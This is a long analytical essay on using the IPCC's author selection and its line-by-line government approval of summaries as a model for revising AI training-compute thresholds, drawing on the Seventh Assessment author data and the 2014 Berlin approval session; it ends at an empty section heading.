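# The IPCC's author selection and line-by-line government approval as a model for reviewing AI compute thresholds

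## Compute thresholds and the IPCC in outline

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law or a treaty, above which a rule applies to the training of an AI system. The rule may be as mild as requiring developers to tell the government about a training run or as severe as forbidding the run. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems its drafters had in mind, and someone has to revise it. One candidate model for that revision is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments nominate scientists, the scientists assess the published research, and governments then approve the summary of the assessment line by line.

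### Training compute and the rules attached to it

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters. This involves elementary arithmetic, and one basic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations in the training process. That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In their example, one Nvidia A100 processor performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

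A threshold compares the total with a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it a "simple decision rule" under which developers above the value face more regulatory scrutiny than developers below it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set the value at 10^26 FLOP and required companies above it to notify the government and share their safety test results. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower value, 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's legislature passed a bill that set a threshold in money instead, at $100 million in training costs, but the governor vetoed it.

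Regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and more compute tends to go with more capability. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and capability tests would then determine which precautions their developers must take.

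*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes something much stricter, an international regime in which states prohibit training above the threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would erode the limit. If the people revising the threshold set a filter slightly wrong, the result is some wasted paperwork or a missed report, but a misplaced prohibition either blocks harmless work or lets through the kind of system that the states had agreed to prevent.

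### Why a fixed number loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves as researchers find better model designs and training methods, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in compute per year. As efficiency improves, he argues, developers become able to train dangerous models in monitored data centres with runs below the limit, so the limit must fall. They also become able to train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, compute-based governance would probably be infeasible. A threshold review, which decides whether and how far to move the limit, can deal only with the runs in monitored data centres.

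The size of the necessary correction is simple to work out. Let h be the halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. After t months there have been t/h halvings, so a limit that began at T0 has to stand at

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

if it is to go on catching the same capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the halving time at roughly 8 months. With h = 8 and a starting limit of 10^25 FLOP, two years contain three halvings, and the limit must come down to an eighth of its first value, 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If nobody lowers it, a developer who stays just under 10^25 FLOP at the end of the two years can build what would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the beginning.

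By the same arithmetic, a revision that arrives d months late leaves the limit too high by a factor of 2^(d/h). For a one-year delay at h = 8, that factor is about 2.8.

The formula for T(t) corrects for only one source of drift, and it assumes that h is constant, which may not hold for long. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that most of the measured gain has come from growing compute budgets. A strict limit might also lengthen h, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, a link that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) investigates. Some methods also improve capability while adding little to the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several: letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, distilling a large model's abilities into a smaller one,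 and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

### Estimating the change and deciding the limit

Every threshold review involves two jobs, estimating how much algorithmic efficiency has changed since the last revision and deciding what the new limit should be. The formula can settle the limit from the estimate alone only if a government's sole aim is to hold capability constant.

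Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only the upper limit on how quickly a compute threshold may need to fall, and they give several reasons why a government might lower it more slowly or even raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are less dangerous than they feared, which would be a reason to raise it. Society may get better at absorbing attacks and failures, or AI may help defenders more than attackers. Cheaper training also lets start-ups and university groups reach capabilities that only the largest companies could once afford, so a falling threshold brings these smaller groups under the rules and adds costs for them and the regulator.

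Uncertainty in the estimate gives governments more room to choose a limit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the halving time at a rounded median of 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using the two ends of that interval in the formula, a limit of 10^25 FLOP should fall to between 2.5 × 10^23 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. Further statistics will not determine where in that range a government should set the limit. Even if they accept the same measurements, a government that fears a catastrophe has reason to choose the bottom, while one that fears for its start-ups may choose the top or refuse to lower the limit at all.

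Writers on compute governance have said more about the need to revise thresholds than about who should do each part of the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should have the power to revise thresholds quickly. It concedes that this does not address how an expert panel would choose the new number, and suggests calibrating it against capability tests. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators review the threshold at least every couple of months. They also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance one tied to the largest existing model, but would still let regulators intervene.

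### How the IPCC is organised

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive." They may set out the consequences of different courses of action but do not tell governments which to take.

The IPCC's 195 member governments form the Panel, which meets in plenary at least once a year and makes the major decisions, including whether to write a report and what its outline and schedule will be. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing, but the IPCC replied that participation remains open to every UN member regardless of any announcement. The Panel's principles, last amended in Batumi (IPCC, 2013), require it to make every effort to reach consensus. If governments still cannot agree on a report, those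 that differ explain their views and can have them recorded. The Panel can also be slow to agree on its own business. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), it settled its 2027 budget in December 2026 but put off the timetable for its next main reports until March.

For each assessment cycle, which lasts roughly six to seven years, the Panel elects a Bureau of 34 scientists to guide the technical work. The Bureau includes the leaders of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies adapt, and Working Group III ways of limiting it. A separate task force develops methods for counting national emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and Bureau members select them. The IPCC does not pay the hundreds of experts who take part.

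Outside experts review the first draft, and anyone with relevant expertise may register to comment. Experts and governments then review the second draft at the same time, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will read. Governments comment in writing once more, on the final draft of the summary, before they meet to approve it. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments for the Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, and its authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. Unless the Panel decides otherwise, the expert review lasts at least six weeks and the joint review at least eight, so the two take at least fourteen weeks, not counting time for revisions.

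Governments endorse the finished texts at three different levels, which the IPCC (2013) defines in its rules of procedure:

- **Approval** means that governments have discussed the material in detail and agreed on it line by line. It applies to every Summary for Policymakers.
- **Adoption** means endorsement section by section. It applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws together the work of the three groups, and to the overview chapters of methodology reports.
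- **Acceptance** means that governments have not gone through the text line by line but regard it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject. It applies to the full reports of the working groups, often well over a thousand pages long.

Line-by-line approval thus applies only to the summary, a small part of the report. Authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the IPCC says they attend the approval session to keep any changes to the summary consistent with the underlying report. After the report is accepted, authors may also change a chapter to match the summary that governments have approved, provided they identify the change in writing.

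The IPCC's process is far better suited to assessing the evidence for a compute threshold than to choosing the threshold. An IPCC-style summary could state how much less compute a given capability now requires, using the IPCC's calibrated language for confidence and likelihood. It could also describe what would happen under a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but it could not recommend either limit because of the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy.

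### The early proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

The idea of copying the IPCC for AI gained prominent backers in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, complained in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it was developing. They wanted an independent body to tell governments which models exist, what those models can do and where they might be in three years. Within a week, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC, as Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*.

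A fuller outline, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues' (2023) *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, followed on 27 October. Its seven signatories included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Their panel would begin as a purely fact-finding exercise and would avoid acquiring "regulatory or policymaking authority". Suleyman and Schmidt had already argued for this limit on the grounds that a body that stays out of policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. They also wanted computer scientists in charge, rather than political appointees or diplomats. Both groups admired the IPCC's synthesis of evidence, but neither text mentions the line-by-line approval that gives governments influence over the result.

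*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. It recommends that the UN run a process similar to the IPCC's, with cycles of several years and deep involvement of member states, because governments that help to write a report are more likely to stand by it. Alongside this process, independent scientists would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year.

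All of these proposals were for assessing AI and its risks, and none gave the new body a limit to set or revise. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes synthesising evidence from forming a consensus. This distinction matters more for thresholds than for general reports on risk. A synthesis can report estimates of a 3-fold and a 60-fold annual gain without reconciling them, but a threshold review has to end with one number in force, so its experts must at least agree on how much weight each estimate deserves.

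### Speed, credibility and political acceptance

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could be quick, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to governments everywhere. These three requirements are also good tests of a review of compute thresholds.

Speed is the easiest to measure, because it can be compared with the halving time. At h = 8, a review that took a full six-year assessment cycle would span nine halvings, and the old limit would be 512 times too high by the time the review was finished. Credibility depends on whether specialists who took no part in the review, including those inside AI companies who can see unpublished results, accept its estimate as a fair reading of the evidence. Political acceptance means that the governments that have to enforce a limit act on the outcome, even those that would have preferred another number.

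A review process that does better on one test often does worse on another. Using only peer-reviewed research makes a review more rigorous but excludes the most current data, much of which belongs to the companies. If officials help with the drafting, their governments are more likely to accept the findings, but the work takes longer and political interests can weaken it. Pouget and colleagues see the danger of this weakening as greatest where the science is most uncertain, as when authors attach likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise.

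## Choosing the authors of the Seventh Assessment Report

In 2025 the IPCC chose 664 people from several thousand nominees to write and check its Seventh Assessment Report. With so many nominees, it could seek balance without running short of qualified people. A body that reviewed compute thresholds would have to recruit from a much smaller field.

### From outline to author list

The IPCC selected authors to fit outlines that governments had already agreed. A scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur drafted the outlines for the three working group reports in December 2024, and governments settled them in Hangzhou at the end of February 2025. The IPCC used to choose authors before agreeing on the outline, as Hughes (2024) explains in *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study based largely on interviews with participants. It changed the order partly because the managers of the Third Assessment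 Report found that the authors already selected lacked the expertise for some sections.

The IPCC (2025) called for nominations in March and closed the call on 17 April. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members could nominate. Scientists could not apply directly and had to approach a focal point, the office that handles IPCC business for a government or an observer organisation. In government this is often the environment ministry or the weather service. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), a Carbon Brief analysis, reports that the national focal point assesses the applications and sends a subset to the IPCC.

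Countries differ widely in how many authors they nominate. Hughes notes that the British government received 154 applications for the Fifth Assessment Report and forwarded them all. Many poorer countries forward none. The IPCC surveyed its members about the Fourth Assessment, and among the focal points that replied, half of those in developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) had nominated nobody, compared with fewer than a tenth of those in developed countries. Only 38 of the 194 members answered, and those that didn't had probably nominated even fewer people.

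The Bureau members responsible for each working group then drew up the lists. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) includes one participant's account of how an earlier selection worked. The selectors first held a vote meant to identify the best-qualified scientists. Staff then proposed names to improve the balance of regions and backgrounds. These two steps filled about 80 per cent of the team, and the selectors chose the rest to cover missing disciplines.

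The three groups presented their choices to the full Bureau on 2 July 2025. The IPCC (2025) sent governments the names on 15 August and published them three days later. The authors first met in early December, about nine months after governments had agreed on the outlines. With the eight-month halving time used earlier, a compute limit left unchanged for those nine months would be about 2.2 times too high before drafting began.

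### Roles and selection criteria

Each chapter usually has two Coordinating Lead Authors, who run the team and are responsible for the whole chapter. Between six and sixteen Lead Authors write its sections. The IPCC's *Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors* defines their main task as synthesising the available literature, and they must record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Two to four Review Editors, who do not draft the chapter, make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the chapter reflects genuine controversies. They report on this to governments in writing.

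Lead Authors may also enlist Contributing Authors, who supply a graph, some data or a passage of text. The Bureau does not select them, and the total of 664 does not include them.

The IPCC's procedures list what the Coordinating Lead Authors and Lead Authors should reflect between them:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise;
- geographical representation, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more;
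- a mixture of people with and without experience of the IPCC;
- gender balance.

The minimum for developing countries is the only number in the list. The other criteria are aims, and the Bureau members who make the selection must report to the Panel on how far they achieved them. In African Arguments' *We’re not quite there yet* (2024), the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, described an equal split between developed and developing countries, but this is a goal of the leadership and is not one of these criteria. The Bureau can still press for the aims, as it did during the selection for the Fifth Assessment, when it asked Working Group I to reconsider the geographical balance of its list.

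### Conflicts of interest

Every Coordinating Lead Author, Lead Author and Review Editor must complete a disclosure form before starting work and report any changes each year. The form asks about employment, consulting, research funding, investments and intellectual property. The IPCC (2024) says an author has a conflict of interest if he or she could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. It treats a strong opinion as bias instead, which is remedied by appointing others who disagree.

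The IPCC (2021) allows author teams to include experts from industry, and one Seventh Assessment author works for the oil company Saudi Aramco. Someone with a conflict of interest can resolve it by selling the investment that causes it or by staying out of the relevant discussions. If neither is possible, a committee may still admit the person in exceptional circumstances, provided that their contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for admitting the person.

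These rules would be hard to apply to an AI company's employee on a threshold review. The employee could sell any shares but would still depend for a salary on a company that would gain or lose directly from the new limit. Recusal works in a climate report because someone with a stake in cement can stay out of the passages on cement. In a threshold review, nearly every chapter bears on the threshold. The committee would therefore have to use its exception routinely, or the review would have to do without people who know the companies' unpublished results.

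Two gaps in the policy would make recruitment easier. It applies only to current interests, so a researcher who had left a company and sold the shares could join at once. It also omits Contributing Authors, so an engineer could supply a company's data to a chapter without declaring anything. That omission may do little harm at the IPCC, where a contributor's graph is one piece of evidence among thousands, but in a threshold review one company's data could move the central estimate.

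### What the selection produced

The IPCC reported a marked change from the Sixth Assessment. Its counts combine Coordinating Lead Authors, Lead Authors and Review Editors. Standring's *Participant Diversity* gives the number of nominees for the Sixth Assessment.

| | Sixth Assessment | Seventh Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Appointed, as a share of nominees | 25% | 18% |
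| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) put the share of women among Sixth Assessment authors at 44 per cent, which would make the recent gain very small. That figure is probably a mistake, because 44 per cent was the share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition, and Hughes also puts the share of women at about a third. Women now make up 52 per cent of authors in Working Group II (impacts and adaptation), 43 per cent in Working Group I and 42 per cent in Working Group III.

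The geographical balance depends on how one counts the authors. The IPCC's 664 experts come from 111 countries. Tandon, who counts authors by where they work, finds 90 countries, with only 42 per cent of authors at institutions in the global south. Her "south" includes Africa, Latin America, Asia except Japan, and most of Oceania, so it does not quite match the IPCC's category. By citizenship, the authors are evenly split between north and south. On these figures, about fifty more authors are citizens of southern countries than work in them.

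Britain has the most authors, with 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions and only five are Saudi citizens. Almost a third of the authors work in Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany and China.

Which count is better depends on the purpose. A Kenyan scientist at a British university may know Kenya well, but she has a British salary and access to a British university's library, and the Kenyan government may not regard her as one of its own. Both counts also hide differences within the developing world. Standring found that countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of Sixth Assessment authors.

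### How American experts were nominated

The State Department had nominated American experts under every previous administration. In 2025 it nominated none, and the United States did not attend the Hangzhou meeting. Soon afterwards ten American universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, as Axios reported in *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). Its members were already registered as observer organisations, so they could nominate people without the government's help. Scientists nominated themselves to the alliance, which submitted 284 names in April, according to *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, a web page of the American Geophysical Union, which hosts the alliance.

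The substitute worked fairly well. Tandon counts 55 authors at American institutions, down from 74 in the Sixth Assessment. The drop was largest among government scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, went from eight authors to one, who was listed as employed there only until the end of April 2025. The alliance has also had to raise money for travel that the government used to support.

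The observers' right to nominate authors would be one of the most useful rules for a threshold review to copy. A government that opposed any compute limit could refuse to nominate anyone. If the United States did this, the review would lose access to many of the people who understand frontier training. Observers could still nominate them, although the US government could still reject the result.

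### Balance on paper and influence in the room

A task group on gender that the IPCC set up in 2018 asked contributors whether taking part gave them influence. It sent a questionnaire to 1,520 people and received 533 replies. At least three-quarters of respondents rated their experience of being respected and listened to as good or excellent. But 52 per cent of the women had seen a woman ignored, compared with 30 per cent of the men, and more than a third of all respondents thought that male scientists dominated the discussions and the writing. Men were also more likely than women to believe that every point of view had been represented (78 per cent compared with 64 per cent). These percentages may not hold for all contributors, because women replied at a higher rate than men and people with a complaint may have been keener to answer.

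Differences between authors from rich and poor countries are harder to measure. Teams usually pair a Coordinating Lead Author from a developed country with one from a developing country or an economy in transition, but all of Hughes's interviews indicated that the one from the developed country leads. She attributes this largely to resources. Authors in rich countries may have research assistants and good access to journals, while some colleagues elsewhere have had to ask them for copies of articles. When the pandemic moved meetings online, poor internet connections cut some authors off altogether. Contributing Authors add to the imbalance, since about 90 per cent of them in the first four assessments came from industrialised countries.

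An author can have little influence even when colleagues are welcoming. In a 2010 survey that Hughes quotes, a Lead Author from a developing country wrote that the team had made such authors welcome, but that "we were out of our intellectual depth". *Climate for women in climate science* (Gay-Antaki and Liverman, 2018) reports a survey of more than 100 women who had been IPCC authors. Many said they were treated well and could influence the text. One African woman, however, said that nobody had ever listened to her, though she described herself as fluent in English and as qualified as anyone on her team. Official statistics on author balance would count both cases as successes, although training or a different appointment might have helped in the first and better chairing in the second.

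Better representation does not seem to have ended exclusion. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own experience of the Sixth Assessment in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. *Adverse Climate*, an essay based on authors' accounts of the same assessment, describes barriers that were particularly evident in Working Group II, which had a higher share of women than either of the other groups. These personal accounts establish that exclusion happened, but they cannot show how common it was or how much it affected the chapters.

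### A 30-person team for a threshold review

The people who estimate algorithmic efficiency seem to be few and closely connected. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month halving time, was joint work by Epoch AI, a research institute, and academics who included a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same MIT group later questioned where the gains come from. Two papers are a small sample, but the expertise is likely to be concentrated because the largest training experiments take place inside a handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, that publish only part of what they learn.

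Climate science was once concentrated too. According to Hughes, 35 authors from 12 countries compiled the first Working Group I report in 1990, and the only Lead Authors from developing countries were one each from Brazil, China and India. The IPCC then had decades to widen its recruitment as the field grew, but a threshold review would need a credible team for its first decision.

Suppose such a review had three chapters: one on measured gains in efficiency, one on methods that raise capability without adding much to total training compute, and one on the effects of different limits. With two Coordinating Lead Authors, six Lead Authors and two Review Editors for each chapter, the team would have 30 members. If the team matched the Seventh Assessment, 15 members would come from developing countries or economies in transition, and 14 would be women. To be as selective as the IPCC was in 2025,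 the review would need about 170 nominees.

Suppose that 60 people in the world can produce or seriously challenge an estimate of the halving time, that 12 of them work in developing countries and that 12 are women. These figures are invented, and a real review would first have to find the true ones. IPCC authorship means several months of unpaid work, so suppose also that half of each group accepts. The team then has 30 willing specialists for its 30 seats, but only six work in developing countries and only six are women. That is nine short of the target for developing countries and eight short of the target for women. Even if eight of the replacements were women working in developing countries, nine seats would have to go to people from outside the specialism, leaving 21 for specialists.

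The result depends heavily on the rule. The IPCC's written minimum, one developing-country author per chapter and normally two, would require three or six people, so the six willing specialists would be enough. Counting by citizenship would also reduce the geographical shortfall. If a quarter of the specialists in rich countries were citizens of developing ones, many of them perhaps Indians and Chinese at American companies, the shortfall would drop from nine to three, though the team would still be eight women short. Because the IPCC counts China as a developing country, a team could also fill all 15 developing-country places with Chinese researchers and report perfect geographical balance without including anyone from Africa or Latin America.

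Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of candidates further. If half of the specialists in developed countries worked for AI companies, a ban on company staff would leave 12 candidates for those countries' 15 seats.

### Scarce expertise and trust

Some IPCC authors think the pursuit of balance has already weakened author teams too much. One Coordinating Lead Author of the Fourth Assessment complained in the 2010 survey that half of the Lead Authors on their chapter were not competent. Another participant argued in a later survey that universities and laboratories should correct the imbalance, and that scientific excellence should remain by far the most important factor in choosing authors. The objection is stronger for a small team. A climate chapter with sixteen Lead Authors can manage with a few who contribute little, but a chapter with six cannot, and an error in the halving time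 would carry directly into the limit.

The usual argument for a broad author team is that a narrow one could write a good report, but it would have little effect. An IPCC insider told Standring and Lidskog that half a dozen well-chosen white European men could write an excellent report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, made a similar point around 1990, saying that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. Nobody has tested this by issuing the same climate report under two different author lists. But the reasoning applies more strongly to a compute limit than to a climate report, because a government can ignore an IPCC finding with few immediate consequences, whereas a limit in a treaty would restrict what its companies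 could do. If all the experts who worked on the limit came from two countries and a few of the leading AI companies, other governments would have an obvious reason to suspect that it protected the leaders.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the review needs more than one kind of expertise. Very few people know what the leading companies have learned about training, and no selection rule can increase their number. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached its estimate by fitting statistical models to published results, and a good statistician or an economist who studies technical change can check such work without having trained a large model. Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia have such people. The nine outsiders in the example would weaken the team if it expected them to supply inside knowledge, but they could strengthen it by rerunning the estimate and looking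 for flaws.

Authors from outside the AI companies would need data, computing time and a salary for the months involved. The IPCC has trouble paying even for travel, and in August 2025 it warned governments that it could not guarantee support for authors from poorer countries throughout the cycle. AI companies can easily release an employee for several months. A threshold review that relied on volunteers would therefore tend to get its most active authors from the industry it was meant to limit, even if the author list looked balanced when announced.

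## Approving the 2014 mitigation summary line by line

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments spent six days in Berlin approving the summary of Working Group III's report on ways to limit climate change. They removed the figures that grouped countries by income or region, and about two-thirds of the text on international cooperation, but the report's chapters kept this material. Delegates using the same procedure to review compute thresholds would eventually have to agree on a number, and most of the methods the Berlin delegates used to reach agreement would not work for that.

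### From the draft to the screen

A small team of the report's authors, usually two from each chapter, drafts the summary. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) found that 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of these drafters in the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. The team learns from governments' written comments which phrases will cause trouble, then has roughly two weeks to revise. The new version often reaches delegates only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The timing is partly tactical, because delegates who get the text early can prepare stronger objections. If they get it too late, however, they spend the first morning complaining.

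A session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the text on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. The authors responsible for that passage sit on the podium beside the chair. Delegates ask for changes, the chair presses them for exact wording, and the authors say whether that wording is still consistent with the chapter.

De Pryck observed plenaries between 2014 and 2022, and in *Governmental Approval* she describes how a single sentence gets approved. It passes without a vote once nobody asks to speak. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they join the authors in a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any agreed wording goes back to the plenary, where other delegates can reopen it.

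In Berlin, governments disputed a draft sentence that attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. According to the *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on environmental talks, Saudi Arabia wanted the period to start in 1970 and the words "fossil fuels" removed. Germany and several others wanted the sentence left alone. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". An informal group then worked out a longer version that kept the reference to fossil fuels and gave about 78 per cent for 1970 to 2010 and "a similar percentage contribution" for 2000 to 2010.

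### Refusal and deletion

The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. De Pryck explains that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it accepted a change without their consent. They use this power against rich countries as well as oil producers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) covers the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, that approved the summary of the Sixth Assessment's Synthesis Report. Germany, with Swiss and American support, wanted a more positive sentence about the trade-offs of new technology. The authors rejected the change, and the plenary approved the sentence as they had written it.

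Authors can use this power to keep false sentences out of the summary, but not to stop governments from deleting true ones. If delegates and authors can't find wording that both accept, they can record the differing views in a footnote to the summary, or governments can agree to delete the passage. Delegates dislike seeing their countries named in footnotes and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes.

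Threatening to name a government in a footnote is useful when that government stands alone. Hughes recounts that Saudi Arabia opposed a sentence in 1995 until it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Authors can also threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who helped to write the Fifth Assessment, recalls that the authors did this when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the assessment's Synthesis Report. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day. In Berlin, however, the objectors were a large group that included China and India, and neither threat was likely to move them.

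### The income groups

The draft summary in Berlin sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown. The magazine Third World Resurgence lists China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and the Bahamas among the countries that raised concerns on the second day. The matter went to a contact group, which met over three days.

The authors defended the grouping on scientific grounds, saying that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed and that four groups separated countries most clearly. Opponents answered that sorting countries by income at one point in time gave biased results and left out history. They also openly objected for political reasons. Governments were then negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and negotiators would draw on the summary. Several of the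 objecting countries fell into the middle- and high-income groups and feared that the charts would put an unfair share of the burden on them and shift attention away from the accumulated emissions of the countries that had industrialised first.

Some opponents proposed dividing the world into developed and developing countries, or into five regions. The authors replied that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method, and to use four groups much like the old ones. Several countries refused this too.

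On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the working group's co-chairs, told the plenary that there was no consensus and proposed deleting the figures. Three figures and part of a fourth were deleted, including one that grouped countries by region. The contact group then tried to save the accompanying text. Many delegates rejected the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries". The authors thought that substitutes such as "some other countries" added nothing, so they proposed deleting the paragraphs. One country asked that the summary at least refer readers to the relevant chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and delegates deleted the references to the two chapter sections that used income groups.

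Those sections remained in the full report, which governments accepted the next day. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, Iraq and others, put its "substantial disagreement" with the income groups on record. Some of the authors later published the missing figures in the journal *Science*. Hughes thinks this made more of an impression on scientists than on governments, which had already kept the material out of the text they would use in the treaty talks.

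*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Delegates sent it to a contact group after a dispute over whether the UN climate convention was the "primary" forum for dealing with climate change. De Pryck reports another conflict, over a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been. The approved version says only that the protocol offers "lessons". The economist Robert Stavins, who had drafted the lost material, complained to the Bureau and published the complaint on his blog. He wrote that in the small groups governments "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". Stavins was hardly neutral, having just lost his own text, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin also thought that positions from the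 treaty talks had carried over into the session.

### How typical Berlin was

Mach and colleagues compared the draft sent to governments with the approved version for all eight summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent, not counting words in figures and tables. The Berlin summary grew by 27 per cent despite unusually heavy cuts, with about one word deleted for every three added. The other three summaries of the Fifth Assessment lost one word for every eight to eleven added.

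The team then examined each revision to one summary, Working Group II's on impacts and adaptation, which governments had approved in Yokohama a little over a week before the Berlin session began. The summary went through 886 revisions after the draft reached governments. Authors had made 598 of them, in whole or in part, before the plenary met, and the other 288 came during the plenary. The researchers assigned each revision one or two of eleven purposes. The table shows some of these purposes as a share of the total at each stage.

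| Purpose of the revision | Before the plenary | In the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

The plenary made a third of the revisions but added almost half of the extra length. Mach and colleagues take this as a sign that governments make the text more useful to themselves by asking for examples and explicit implications.

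Three of the four people who coded the summary had edited the volume it came from, including Christopher Field, who had co-chaired Working Group II. They chose that summary because they knew it best, which helped them recognise why a phrase had changed but also gave them a stake in the results. Katharine Mach assigned the purposes, and another team member, Patrick Freeman, checked them.

The list of purposes matters more than who applied it, because it has no category for changes that protect a government's interests. If a delegate had a sentence softened to help his country in the treaty talks, the coders would probably have filed it under "balance" or "emphasis". A tally also gives a corrected typing error the same weight as a lost finding. The 288 revisions made in plenary understate what governments changed, because the authors' 598 revisions were mostly replies to government comments.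 Governments also have some influence before anything is drafted. De Pryck notes that authors may censor themselves when they expect a fight, and comparing drafts cannot show what they left out from the start.

Observers and insiders agree about ordinary revisions, though. De Pryck thinks that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some give abstract statements a needed "reality check". Hughes finds that most interventions only swap words or reorder sentences. Mach and colleagues concede that heavy deletions like those in Berlin may distort a summary. So the typical revision is harmless or helpful, and political revisions cluster around the few passages that affect what a country might have to do. In a threshold review, the passage most like these would be the limit itself.

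### Who was left in Interlaken

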